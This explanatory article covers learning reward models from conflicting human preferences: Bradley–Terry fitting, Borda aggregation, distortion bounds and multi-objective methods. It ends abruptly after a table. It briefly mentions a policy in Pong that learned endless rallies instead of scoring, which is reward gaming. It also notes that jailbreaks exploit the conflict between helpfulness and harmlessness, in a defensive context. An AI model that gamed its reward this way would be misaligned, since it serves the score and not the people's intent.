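# Learning separate reward models from conflicting human preferences

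## How preferences become rewards, and where conflict enters

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its actions a numerical score, called a reward, and shifting its behaviour toward whatever scores higher. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for that score, but people can tell good behaviour from bad. Developers therefore often show people two examples of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a model to the answers. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are partly trained this way. The standard version produces a single score, but people's answers contradict one another when they apply different criteria or weigh the same criteria differently.

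Suppose two operators, Ana and Ben, judge the same video clips of a legged robot learning to run. Ana wants speed, while Ben wants smooth motion and low energy use. In one pair, clip 1 shows the robot bounding forward in long strides, and clip 2 shows a low, even gait that covers less ground. Ana picks clip 1, Ben picks clip 2, and neither has made a mistake. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly this case on a simulated robot, with one person judging for fast forward motion and another for calm, low-effort motion.

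### From comparisons to a policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure that most later work follows. A person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and says that one is better, that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them. The developer discards the pairs she cannot compare. In the paper's experiments, an answer took three to five seconds on average.

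The developer then fits a reward model, a neural network that takes what the robot observed and did at each moment and returns a number. Adding these numbers over a clip gives the clip's score, $R$. To connect scores with answers, the developer assumes that the chance of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Only the difference in scores matters, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. With a gap of 0, the person is equally likely to prefer either clip. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring clip, and a gap of 2 means 88%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reward models built on this assumption as the canonical kind.

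Fitting means choosing the network's parameters to minimise the cross-entropy loss over all recorded comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\big].$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 if the person chose clip 1 and 0 if she chose clip 2, $\mu_2$ is the reverse, and a tie sets both to one half. Suppose the network gives clip 1 an 88% chance. The comparison then adds about 0.13 to the loss if she chose clip 1 and about 2.13 if she chose clip 2, so the loss penalizes confident wrong predictions much more than confident right ones.

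Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, the rule that turns what the robot observes into what it does next, to collect as much predicted reward as possible. The improved policy produces new clips to compare, and the cycle repeats. Repeating the cycle helps prevent unintended behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start, a program learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, and played endless identical rallies. With comparisons spread through training, 700 were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks.

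In those experiments, Christiano and colleagues removed the original tasks' penalty on large torques, the twisting forces at the robot's joints, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. A teacher (the human or scripted source of the comparisons for one objective) who cares about energy, as Ben does, can only judge how strenuous the motion looks. A reward model fitted to Ben's answers therefore learns visible effort, which may or may not track battery use.

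For language models, the comparison is between two written responses to the same prompt instead of two clips. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the usual objective for the policy as expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the model that training started from. They also point out that when the penalty is weak, a small gap in reward between two responses can move a large share of the model's output from one to the other, so a minor fault in how the reward model reconciled its labels can cause a large fault in behaviour.

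### Three sources of contradictory labels

Suppose many people label Ana and Ben's pair, and clip 1 wins 70% of the time. Considered alone, this pair adds least to the loss when the predicted chance that clip 1 wins is 0.7, which means a score gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The percentage and the fitted gap are the same whether seven in ten operators reliably favour speed, a single operator wavers between speed and smoothness and chooses speed seven times in ten, or everyone prefers clip 1 and 30% of the labels are slips.

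Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, group these cases under the term hidden context, which means anything that affects a person's answer but is not available to the reward model. They add a further case, in which the person sees something that the learner does not. They prove that a single reward model fitted to such data ranks options by the Borda count, a voting rule. The shared term is useful for the mathematics, but it hides differences that matter to a developer deciding what to do about the contradictions, because the cases call for conflicting remedies.

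One person's preferences can conflict when she cares about several criteria. If she wants both speed and safety, she has no clear answer when one clip is faster and the other safer, and asking her again, or asking more people like her, does not supply one. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with real robots in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. In a task that required moving toast to a plate, one attempt might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another might use the spatula but drop the toast. They had annotators name a criterion in their own words and compare the two attempts on that criterion alone. On the toast task, 295 pairs yielded 1,477 such judgements under 41 different labels. Each judgement took about half as long as a single overall one, since the time spent watching the videos was spread over several judgements,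 but with five judgements per pair, the total time per pair still increased.

Asking about each criterion separately helps less when the conflict is between people with different preferences. Ana and Ben may agree about which clip is faster and which is smoother, and still disagree about which to choose. The developer therefore needs a record of who gave each label. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) explains that the hidden context persists from one of a person's labels to the next. If Ben chose the smooth gait in this pair, he will probably choose it in the next one too. A method that discards identities and estimates only a spread of scores for each clip can detect that people disagree about the clip, but it cannot determine which scores for different clips reflect the same preferences.

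*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often annotators disagree, using the individual labels behind two datasets used to train language models. In MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs of responses and four annotators for each, preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators for each, they diverged on 24%. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. The preferred length and level of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses, which some annotators miss or forgive, played a part in 14% and 24%. They attribute more than three quarters of the disagreements to taste, style or prompts that allow more than one reading. The sorting required judgement, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they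 labelled the same examples, so the exact shares are less reliable than the broad finding that most of the disagreement did not come from carelessness.

Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models, even when trained on every individual label, gave contested pairs score gaps similar to those of pairs on which annotators agreed. The 70% calculation above is therefore somewhat optimistic about the standard method. A real network has to generalise across thousands of different pairs, and its score gap for a contested pair may not reflect the disagreement.

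Some conflict comes from plain error, as when a person misreads the clip or presses the wrong button. The Bradley–Terry model allows for a noisy labeller, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, but its predicted chance of a wrong answer shrinks toward zero as the gap in scores grows. People also make mistakes on easy cases, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a fixed 10% chance that an answer was random.

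Averaging works well against random labeling errors. If everyone prefers clip 1 and a random tenth of the labels are flipped, clip 1 still wins 90% of the comparisons and the reward model still ranks it first. Collecting more labels helps, as do better annotator training, clearer guidelines and better interfaces, all listed in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). But averaging Ana's and Ben's preferences produces a score that neither of them would give. Splitting the data by person addresses their disagreement, but leaves each reward model with fewer labels over which mistakes can cancel out.

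Developers differ on how they distinguish error from disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses "disagreement" only for cases where annotators put two responses in the same order but differ in degree, as when one rates the pair good and normal and another rates it good and bad. Ana and Ben order the clips in opposite ways, so their conflict would not count as disagreement under that definition.

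*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on decades of survey research to raise the more awkward possibility that people asked for an opinion often produce one on the spot without having held any. Psychologists call these answers non-attitudes. They differ from mistakes because the person has no true answer to misreport, so a separate reward model for such an annotator would preserve preferences the annotator never had. None of the three remedies deals with this, and a developer who keeps everyone's feedback separate has to assume that non-attitudes are rare enough, or at least random enough, to tolerate.

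### Two objectives in numbers

Suppose the developer has one reward model for Ana and another for Ben. Each model provides an objective, which is one thing to maximise. An objective can be a criterion, such as safety, or one person's overall preference. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) discusses both uses. In this example, each person's overall preference is also a criterion, because Ana cares only about speed and Ben cares only about smooth, economical motion.

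The robot now receives a vector reward $(r_{\text{Ana}}, r_{\text{Ben}})$, with one entry for each objective, instead of a single number. Each policy then has two totals. The figures below are invented, and the last three columns give weighted sums of the two totals.

| Policy | Ana's total | Ben's total | Equal weights | 80% Ana, 20% Ben | 20% Ana, 80% Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | **8.2** | 2.8 |
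| Canter | 8 | 5 | **6.5** | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Jog | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Walk | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 3.4 | **7.6** |
| Stumble | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Stumble is a bad policy because Canter is better for both operators. Switching between any two of the other four policies helps one operator and hurts the other. These four make up the Pareto front, the outcomes from which no available policy improves one objective without worsening another. Ranking these policies from the two totals requires an aggregation rule, which combines several objectives into one.

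The most common rule is the weighted sum, a form of scalarisation (any rule that turns a vector of rewards into one number). Walk wins when Ana's weight is below 0.4, Canter wins between 0.4 and two thirds, and Sprint wins above that. Jog never wins, although it is on the Pareto front. An even mixture of Canter and Walk, averaged over many runs, would give Ana the same 5 as Jog and give Ben 7, which is more than he gets from Jog, so some other gait always has a higher weighted sum. Yet a developer who wanted the fastest gait that gives Ben at least 6 would choose Jog. This is why Vamplew and colleagues warn that a weighted sum, though simple to optimise, can miss what people want, and why some methods use non-linear rules instead.

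A developer can also train several policies with different weights and keep them all. Sprint, Canter and Walk would together form a policy set.

### Three places to merge the conflict

If Ana and Ben share one robot, it can follow only one policy at a time, so something has to turn their two sets of preferences into one course of action. The developer can let this happen at any of three stages.

*In the data.* The developer combines all the comparisons, removes the names and fits a pooled reward model, a single model of everyone's labels. The developer then trains one policy on that model. Nobody explicitly sets a weight for Ana or Ben. The balance between them depends on how many comparisons each supplied, which clips they saw and how the loss treats contradictions. Replacing several people's labels with their majority vote before fitting also belongs in this category, since it settles the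 conflict before any reward model exists.

*In the reward.* The developer keeps each operator's comparisons in a separate feedback stream and fits one reward model to each stream. A fixed scalarisation, a rule chosen before the policy is trained, then combines the two scores into one. With equal weights, the robot in the table learns to canter. Some developers prefer a rule that gives extra weight to whichever operator is faring worst. The result is again a single policy, but this time the trade-off is an explicit choice that others can inspect.

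The developer fits separate reward models as before, trains a set of policies across a range of weights, and lets people choose one after training. Ana and Ben can watch Sprint, Canter and Walk before choosing. If their priorities change, they can switch to another policy in the set without retraining.

Separate reward models can thus be combined using a trade-off fixed in advance, so the case for learning objectives separately does not by itself justify leaving the balance open. Even with a set of policies to choose from, the operators still have to settle on one gait. Vamplew and colleagues suggest consultation or a vote, which they expect to be slow and subject to the familiar limits of voting systems.

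## Theory: what one reward model learns from pooled preferences

A pooled reward model ranks options by Borda count if it has unlimited data and can give each option any score. Jean-Charles de Borda introduced this count as a voting rule in the 18th century.

### The Borda theorem

An option's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The options might be clips of a robot or responses to one prompt. The alternative is drawn from all the options, including the option being scored, so that every option is compared with the same set. Comparing an option with itself counts as a tie, worth half a win.

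The theorem assumes infinitely many comparisons, which give the exact share of people who prefer one option to the other in every pair. It also assumes that the developer draws both options in a pair independently from the same distribution, and that each option can receive any score regardless of the others' scores. The loss must also reach its minimum at finite scores. Halpern and colleagues assume this, while Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee it by adding a small penalty on large scores.

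The proof is short. Write $P(a \succ b)$ for the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, $r(a)$ for the fitted score of $a$, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. If the learner raises $r(a)$ slightly, the loss changes in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[\sigma(r(a)-r(b)) - P(a \succ b)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_b$ is the average over opponents. At the minimum this must equal zero, so

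$$\mathbb{E}_b\,\sigma(r(a)-r(b)) = \mathbb{E}_b\,P(a \succ b) = \text{Borda}(a).$$

The model's average predicted win rate for each option therefore equals the option's actual average win rate. With the fitted scores fixed, let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_b\,\sigma(t-r(b))$ be the average predicted win rate of an option with score $t$ against opponents $b$. Every term in $f$ rises with $t$, so $f$ does too. Since $\text{Borda}(a) = f(r(a))$ for every option, options with higher Borda scores always have higher fitted scores. The penalty on large scores adds another term that rises with $t$, so the order stays the same.

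Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Zermelo assumed that a single set of underlying strengths had generated the results. The proof above doesn't make this assumption, so it also applies to a population whose members want different things. It guarantees the right average for each option, but it guarantees nothing about any particular pair.

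### When the majority's favourite loses

Suppose 60% of teachers rank three options $x, y, z$ and the other 40% rank them $y, z, x$. Everyone answers according to their ranking, and the developer asks about each pair of options equally often.

Option $x$ scores 0.5 against itself and 0.6 against each of the others, so its Borda score, the average of the three, is $1.7/3$, or about 0.57. Option $y$ scores 0.4 against $x$, 0.5 against itself and 1 against $z$, for an average of about 0.63. Option $z$ averages 0.30. The pooled reward model therefore ranks $y$ highest, although 60% of teachers put $x$ first and $x$ would win a direct vote against either of the other options.

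Solving the equations gives $y$ a score about 0.31 above $x$, and $x$ a score about 1.24 above $z$. The model's predictions then look like this:

| Comparison | Share of teachers | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ preferred to $y$ | 60% | 42% |
| $x$ preferred to $z$ | 60% | 78% |
| $y$ preferred to $z$ | 100% | 82% |

The average for $x$ is 60% in both columns, as the theorem requires, but the model picks the wrong winner between $x$ and $y$. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes perfect data.

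The result also depends on how often $z$ appears, even though no teacher ranks it first. If $z$ made up less than a fifth of the options drawn for comparison, $x$ would have the highest Borda score without any teacher changing their mind. This matters for language models, which tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the developer has to decide what counts as close.

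Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. This replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win. In the example, this changes the winner to $x$, which wins both of its votes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the 60% group, whose favourite is $x$, falsely claims to rank $z$ above $y$, the main rival to $x$. The score of $y$ drops to 0.43, the score of $z$ rises to 0.50, and $x$ wins with 0.57.

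Still, $y$ is a reasonable choice. Choosing $x$ would give 40% of teachers the option they like least, while $y$ is everyone's first or second choice. Borda generally favours options that many people find acceptable over options that a narrow majority loves and others strongly oppose. A developer may want this for a chatbot that has to give everybody the same answer. The classic complaint about Borda, which Halpern and colleagues also report, is that it favours bland options.

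### Strength of preference

Rankings do not show how much better one option is than another. The table below gives two invented sets of utilities, which are numbers for how much each group values each option. Both sets produce the rankings in the example, so they lead to the same labels and the same pooled reward model.

| Option | Case 1: 60% group | Case 1: 40% group | Case 1: average | Case 2: 60% group | Case 2: 40% group | Case 2: average |
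|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 10 | 0 | **6.0** | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| $y$ | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 9 | 10 | **9.4** |
| $z$ | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |

Choosing $y$ yields less than half the achievable average utility in case 1 but is clearly best in case 2. No method can distinguish the two cases from these labels alone.

Real people are less consistent than these teachers, but they waver more when two options are close in value, so their inconsistency carries some information about how strongly they prefer one. Averaging across people loses that information. Suppose everyone values $x$ above $y$ by 0.41 units and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, so that $x$ wins 60% of the time. It also wins 60% of the time if seven people in ten favour $x$ by 1.78 units and three in ten favour $y$ by 6. Yet the average person favours $x$ by 0.41 in the first population and $y$ by 0.55 in the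 second. Halpern and colleagues show that such pairs of populations exist whenever the chance of choosing an option is not a straight-line function of the difference in utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Pooled training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This helps the majority slightly and seriously harms the students who need the money.

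They also show that pooling alone does not cause the problem. If people gave numerical ratings instead of comparisons, and the developer fitted them by least squares, the pooled model would converge on the average utility even if the developer didn't know who gave each rating. This works only if people use the rating scale in the same way. One attraction of comparisons is that they don't require this.

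### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem assumes that the model can score each option independently. If everyone ranks $a$ above $b$, then $a$ has the higher Borda score, so such a model also scores $a$ above $b$. A real reward model has to score options it has never seen, so it computes scores from features that options share. Changing the score of one option then changes the scores of others.

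Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that this sharing can make the model reverse a preference everybody holds. They study linear rewards, which multiply each feature of an option by a weight and add the results. This resembles a common design in which a developer freezes a language model's internal representation and trains only a final layer.

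The construction has three options with two features each, $a = (2,1)$, $b = (1,1)$ and $c = (0,0)$. A majority ranks them $a, b, c$, and the rest rank them in reverse. The best fit under the Bradley–Terry loss scores $b$ halfway between $a$ and $c$. A linear reward can do this only with a positive weight on the first feature and zero weight on the second.

We now add a near-copy of each option. The copies $a'$, $b'$ and $c'$ are slightly to the left of the originals, and $c'$ is also slightly higher than $c$. Both groups prefer $c'$ to $c$. The majority prefers it because it is higher and they care a great deal about the second feature, while the minority prefers it because it is further left and they want the first feature to be as low as possible. But with all six options, the fitted weights must still be close to the earlier ones, which reward the first feature and give the second almost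 no weight. The model therefore scores $c$ above $c'$.

The contested comparisons are numerous and involve large differences in features, so they determine the weights. The unanimous pair has hardly any influence because its features differ only slightly. Ge and colleagues show that the same failure occurs with any loss in a broad class of convex functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. A reward model fitted with such a loss can also contradict a complete ranking that a majority supports on every pair.

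Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, apply the result to written principles instead of people. If each principle acts as a voter, the theorem implies that one response can be more helpful and less toxic than another and still receive a lower reward. A richer reward model does not avoid this problem in general. Reversals can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Their polynomial construction needs more options as the degree rises, from 8 at degree two to 14 at degree three. Extra capacity therefore removes a given counterexample, but a larger one can still exist.

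Researchers have proposed three kinds of repair. In the first, Ge and colleagues replace the loss with a voting procedure that fills the ranking from the top. For each position, the procedure considers only the options that a linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and it chooses the one that wins the most head-to-head votes. This works if each person's ranking fits some linear reward, but a developer can check that condition only by asking people for complete rankings.

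Hollender and Kraiczy change the data rather than the loss. They prove that, under further technical assumptions, a linear fit respects unanimity if the compared pairs differ equally often in every direction of feature space and always by the same distance. The fit can still violate majority rankings. The condition is idealised, but it gives developers a reason to check whether a few large, common differences dominate their comparisons.

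Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the data as given and allow a small correction to each option's linear score. They look for the smallest total correction that makes the rewards respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as can be satisfied together. An unseen response has no correction, so their preferred method also penalises mistakes that the linear score makes on its own.

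They tested this on rankings of AI-written statements, with five people ranking four statements on each of 500 questions. The ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of other majority preferences. Their method reduced these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%. These figures measure agreement with the observed rankings, not how well either model would predict preferences over new statements. They suggest that, in practice, the ordinary model rarely reverses a unanimous preference but fairly often overrides a smaller majority.

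### How much average welfare pooling costs

A developer might accept these failures if the policy still served people well on average. Economists measure the risk that it won't with *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a rule delivers. They take the worst case over all populations that could have produced the same comparisons. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means that the rule may deliver only half the best achievable average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, applies the measure to language-model training, including the usual case in which the policy must stay close to a reference model.

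The results assume that people's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model. The parameter $\beta$ multiplies the difference in utility between two options, so people answer more consistently when $\beta$ is higher. When the utilities differ by 1, the largest possible difference, a person chooses the better option only 73% of the time if $\beta = 1$, but over 99% if $\beta = 5$.

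Pooling does well when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 1$, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the whole range of possible utility differences, with a slope between 0.197 and 0.25. An extra unit of utility therefore adds roughly the same amount to an option's win rate no matter who receives it, so the Borda score approximately measures average utility. The slope limits also bound how far the Borda winner can fall short of the option with the highest average utility. Each unit by which some people prefer the Borda winner adds at most 0.25 to its lead over that option, and each unit by which others prefer that option subtracts at least 0.197. Since the Borda winner's lead can't be negative, its average utility is at least $0.197/0.25$, or 79%, of the highest. The strongest argument for pooling is that a single reward model fitted to anonymous comparisons comes close to maximising average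 welfare if individuals are noisy enough.

The same calculation guarantees only 42% at $\beta = 2$. Halpern and colleagues restate more refined bounds, which show that the worst-case distortion of the pooled fit grows at least in proportion to $\beta$ and at most in proportion to $\beta^2$. These bounds apply when the developer drops the penalty for drifting from the starting model. More reliable answers increase the worst-case distortion because a person who always picks the better option gives no clue about how much better it is.

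Some of this loss is unavoidable. If each person supplies only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion much below $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the exact limit for every $\beta$:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta+1}{e^\beta-1}.$$

This comes to about 1.08 at $\beta = 1$, 1.31 at $\beta = 2$ and 2.53 at $\beta = 5$.

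Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It skips the reward model and searches for a policy whose responses people prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. In the three-option example, it would choose $x$. If majorities prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, it mixes the three. The method still pools anonymous labels, so for consistent annotators, at least half of the pooled reward model's worst-case distortion comes from forcing preferences onto a single scale rather than from discarding annotators' identities.

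The strength of these guarantees depends on the value of $\beta$ for real annotators, which cannot be determined from pooled data. Findings by Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of the conflict in language-model data comes from real differences between people rather than noisy answers, and the guarantees are weakest in that case.

### Detecting disagreement without names

Pooled labels can still reveal that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each option a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score. It trains on the same anonymous comparisons.

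Suppose a good answer beats a poor one 90% of the time, and half the population loves a third answer while the other half hates it. The third answer wins about half its comparisons against each of the other two. No single score for the third answer can produce this pattern, because it would have to equal both the good answer's score and the poor one's. A wide spread of scores can produce it, because the third answer then sometimes scores above both and sometimes below both.

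Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic that combines two kinds of judgement. In one part, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other, the one that better avoided assisting with a harmful request. The reward model was not given the instruction each rater had followed, but its outputs indicated that an input was missing and showed greater uncertainty where the two goals conflicted. The researchers' summary measure is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. A low share suggests that something outside the responses is affecting the labels.

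The spread can also help counter jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Many jailbreaks work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. When Siththaranjan and colleagues lowered the scores of responses with a wide spread, the reward model preferred jailbroken responses much less often.

The method cannot identify the source of a spread, so an answer that is hard to assess can look like one that divides people. When there are only two options and a 50–50 split, comparisons also cannot distinguish a population that does not care from one divided into two groups with strong opposing preferences.

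### When it matters who gave which label

How much a developer needs to know about labellers depends on what the policy is supposed to achieve. Suppose one response gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, so a developer who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either. A developer who wants to avoid leaving people badly off would choose the first. Halpern and colleagues report that this second developer cannot tell which response to prefer from one comparison per person, even when preferences have a simple linear form. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full mix of preference types. The developer only needs to know which two labels came from the same person, not anyone's name or demographic group.

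*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) aims to protect the worst-off group. It starts from an impossibility result for populations whose subgroups have different preferences. In a simple version, one group chooses $x$ over $y$ 90% of the time and another does so 20% of the time. Any single predicted probability is then off by at least 35 percentage points for at least one group. A model fitted to the pooled data moves towards the larger group's rate, so the smaller group usually gets the larger error.

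Their remedy is to group people by how they label, fit a reward model to each group, and train one policy to maximize the expected reward of the worst-off group. In case 1 of the utility table, this rule would choose $y$ over $x$ because $y$ gives the worse-off group 2 and $x$ gives it 0, even though $x$ has more than twice the average utility. The rule is no more neutral than Borda. Its trade-off is deliberate rather than accidental, and it can let a small group with unusual tastes determine the outcome for everyone.

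Knowing who gave which label can matter even to a developer who only wants the highest average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali et al., 2025) considers a population of distinct user types who must share one policy. The best policy maximises the average of the types' rewards, and finding it requires information about the annotators that pooled labels lack. Even a little of this information brings a substantial improvement.

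A system that can recognise its users need not apply the same policy to all of them. Brodkey and colleagues describe two equally common types of user, each of whom values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats both types alike has an average value of 0.5, no matter how much the developer knows about them, while a policy that recognises each type achieves 1. They tested a version of this idea with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback and 1.08 under a method that used group membership. A developer could use this remedy for a chatbot with user accounts, but not for the robot that Ana and Ben share.

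## Theory: what separate feedback can recover, and what it leaves undecided

The Borda results concern mixed labels from people who want different things. If Ana's comparisons are kept separate from Ben's, each set comes from one teacher with one ordering of the clips, which is the case the Bradley–Terry model describes. The developer then has two ordinary reward-learning problems.

### One stream per objective

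A single stream determines a teacher's reward only up to an added constant, because her answers depend on differences in score. With limited data, the reward model also puts some pairs in the wrong order. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a bound on how often. For any margin $k$, the share of pairs in the right order is, with high probability, at least

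$$\text{share of pairs whose true scores differ by at least } k \;-\; \frac{C}{k^2\lambda}.$$

Here $C$ shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and $\lambda$ measures connectivity, which is how well the comparisons link the options. If Ana compares slow gaits only with slow gaits and fast gaits only with fast ones, her answers can't determine the gap between the two groups, however many she gives. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) uses the same two quantities, margin and connectivity, to study how the choice of pairs affects learning. A developer with two teachers has to check connectivity separately for each, since a good spread of pairs for Ana doesn't improve the connectivity of Ben's comparisons.

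This reduction assumes that somebody listed the objectives before collecting any labels. If no stream covers loudness, no reward model will penalise a loud gait. It also assumes that every label went into the right stream. Suppose Ana and Ben share a login, and a quarter of the labels in Ana's stream are Ben's. This changes nothing for pairs on which they agree, but where they disagree, only 75% of the labels match Ana's choice, even if she always chooses the same way. The best-fitting score gap for such a pair is then about 1.1. Sorting errors therefore shrink the score gaps where people disagree, and separate streams are meant to preserve those disagreements.

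### Sharing structure between teachers

Several researchers try to make up for the smaller number of comparisons in each stream by assuming that teachers' rewards have a common structure.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, describe each response by $d$ features and give each teacher a linear reward, a list of $d$ weights on those features. Fitting one such reward alone from $n$ comparisons gives a squared error of order $d/n$. They then assume that all $M$ teachers' lists are combinations of the same $r$ underlying lists, with $r$ much smaller than $d$. The learner fits the shared lists to everyone's data and a separate set of $r$ coefficients to each teacher's. With probability $1-\delta$, every teacher's squared error is at most a constant times

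$$\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right).$$

The middle term accounts for learning the shared lists, a burden split among the teachers. With 1,000 features, three shared lists, 1,000 teachers and $\delta = 0.05$, the bracket is about 81, compared with 1,000 for separate fitting. The constants are unknown, so the ratio is only a rough guide. With two teachers and two shared lists, as with Ana and Ben, the bracket is nearly 14,000, so the bound does not guarantee any gain over separate fitting.

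The theorem assumes that the learner knows which teacher gave each comparison, that the teachers' coefficients vary enough to reveal all $r$ directions, and that $n$, the number of comparisons per teacher, is well above $d$. The last condition excludes a new user who has answered a dozen questions, which is the case where sharing would help most.

Low-rank reward modelling, a method that *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) adopts from earlier work, is designed for that case. The developer learns $K$ basic reward models from a large group of annotators, then holds those models fixed and fits only $K$ weights for each newcomer, which takes very few comparisons. If a newcomer cares about something that nobody in the original group cared about, no choice of $K$ weights can represent her preferences.

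Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) also analyse shared representations in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, and add the option of sorting users into clusters with one reward model each. They describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. A cluster's model is trained on more data than an individual's would be, but it fits each member less closely.

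### A teacher who may answer "incomparable"

Suppose there is only one operator, and she cares about both speed and smoothness. The developer could ask her two questions about each pair of clips, one for each criterion. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, ask what the developer can learn from a single question. The operator may answer that the first clip is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable because each is better on a different criterion. Christiano and colleagues discarded incomparable pairs, but Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence of a conflict between objectives. They cite experiments in which people postponed a choice more often when the options conflicted, and chose more consistently when they were allowed to postpone.

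Bianconi's *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback* gives the example of a self-driving car that should arrive quickly, drive safely, obey traffic law and keep its passengers comfortable. Few people could write a numerical reward for these goals, but most could say whether one trip was plainly better than another or whether each was better in some ways.

Drago and colleagues turn the four answers into a *multi-objective Bradley–Terry model*. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is $e^{\text{score}}$ divided by the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over all four. With two objectives, let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the first clip's advantage on each. The scores are:

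- first better: $(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)/2$
- second better: $-(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)/2$
- equally good: $a$
- incomparable: $b + g\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|/\sqrt{2}$

The constants $a$ and $b$ describe how readily she gives the last two answers, and $g$ describes how sensitive she is to conflict. With more than two objectives, the spread of the advantages replaces the gap between the two. The table below applies the model to policies from the earlier example, with speed and smoothness as the two totals and $a = 0.5$, $b = -1$ and $g = 0.5$.

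| Pair | Advantages | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canter and Stumble | (4, 1) | 81% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| Sprint and Walk | (8, −8) | 1% | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| Two identical clips | (0, 0) | 25% | 25% | 41% | 9% |

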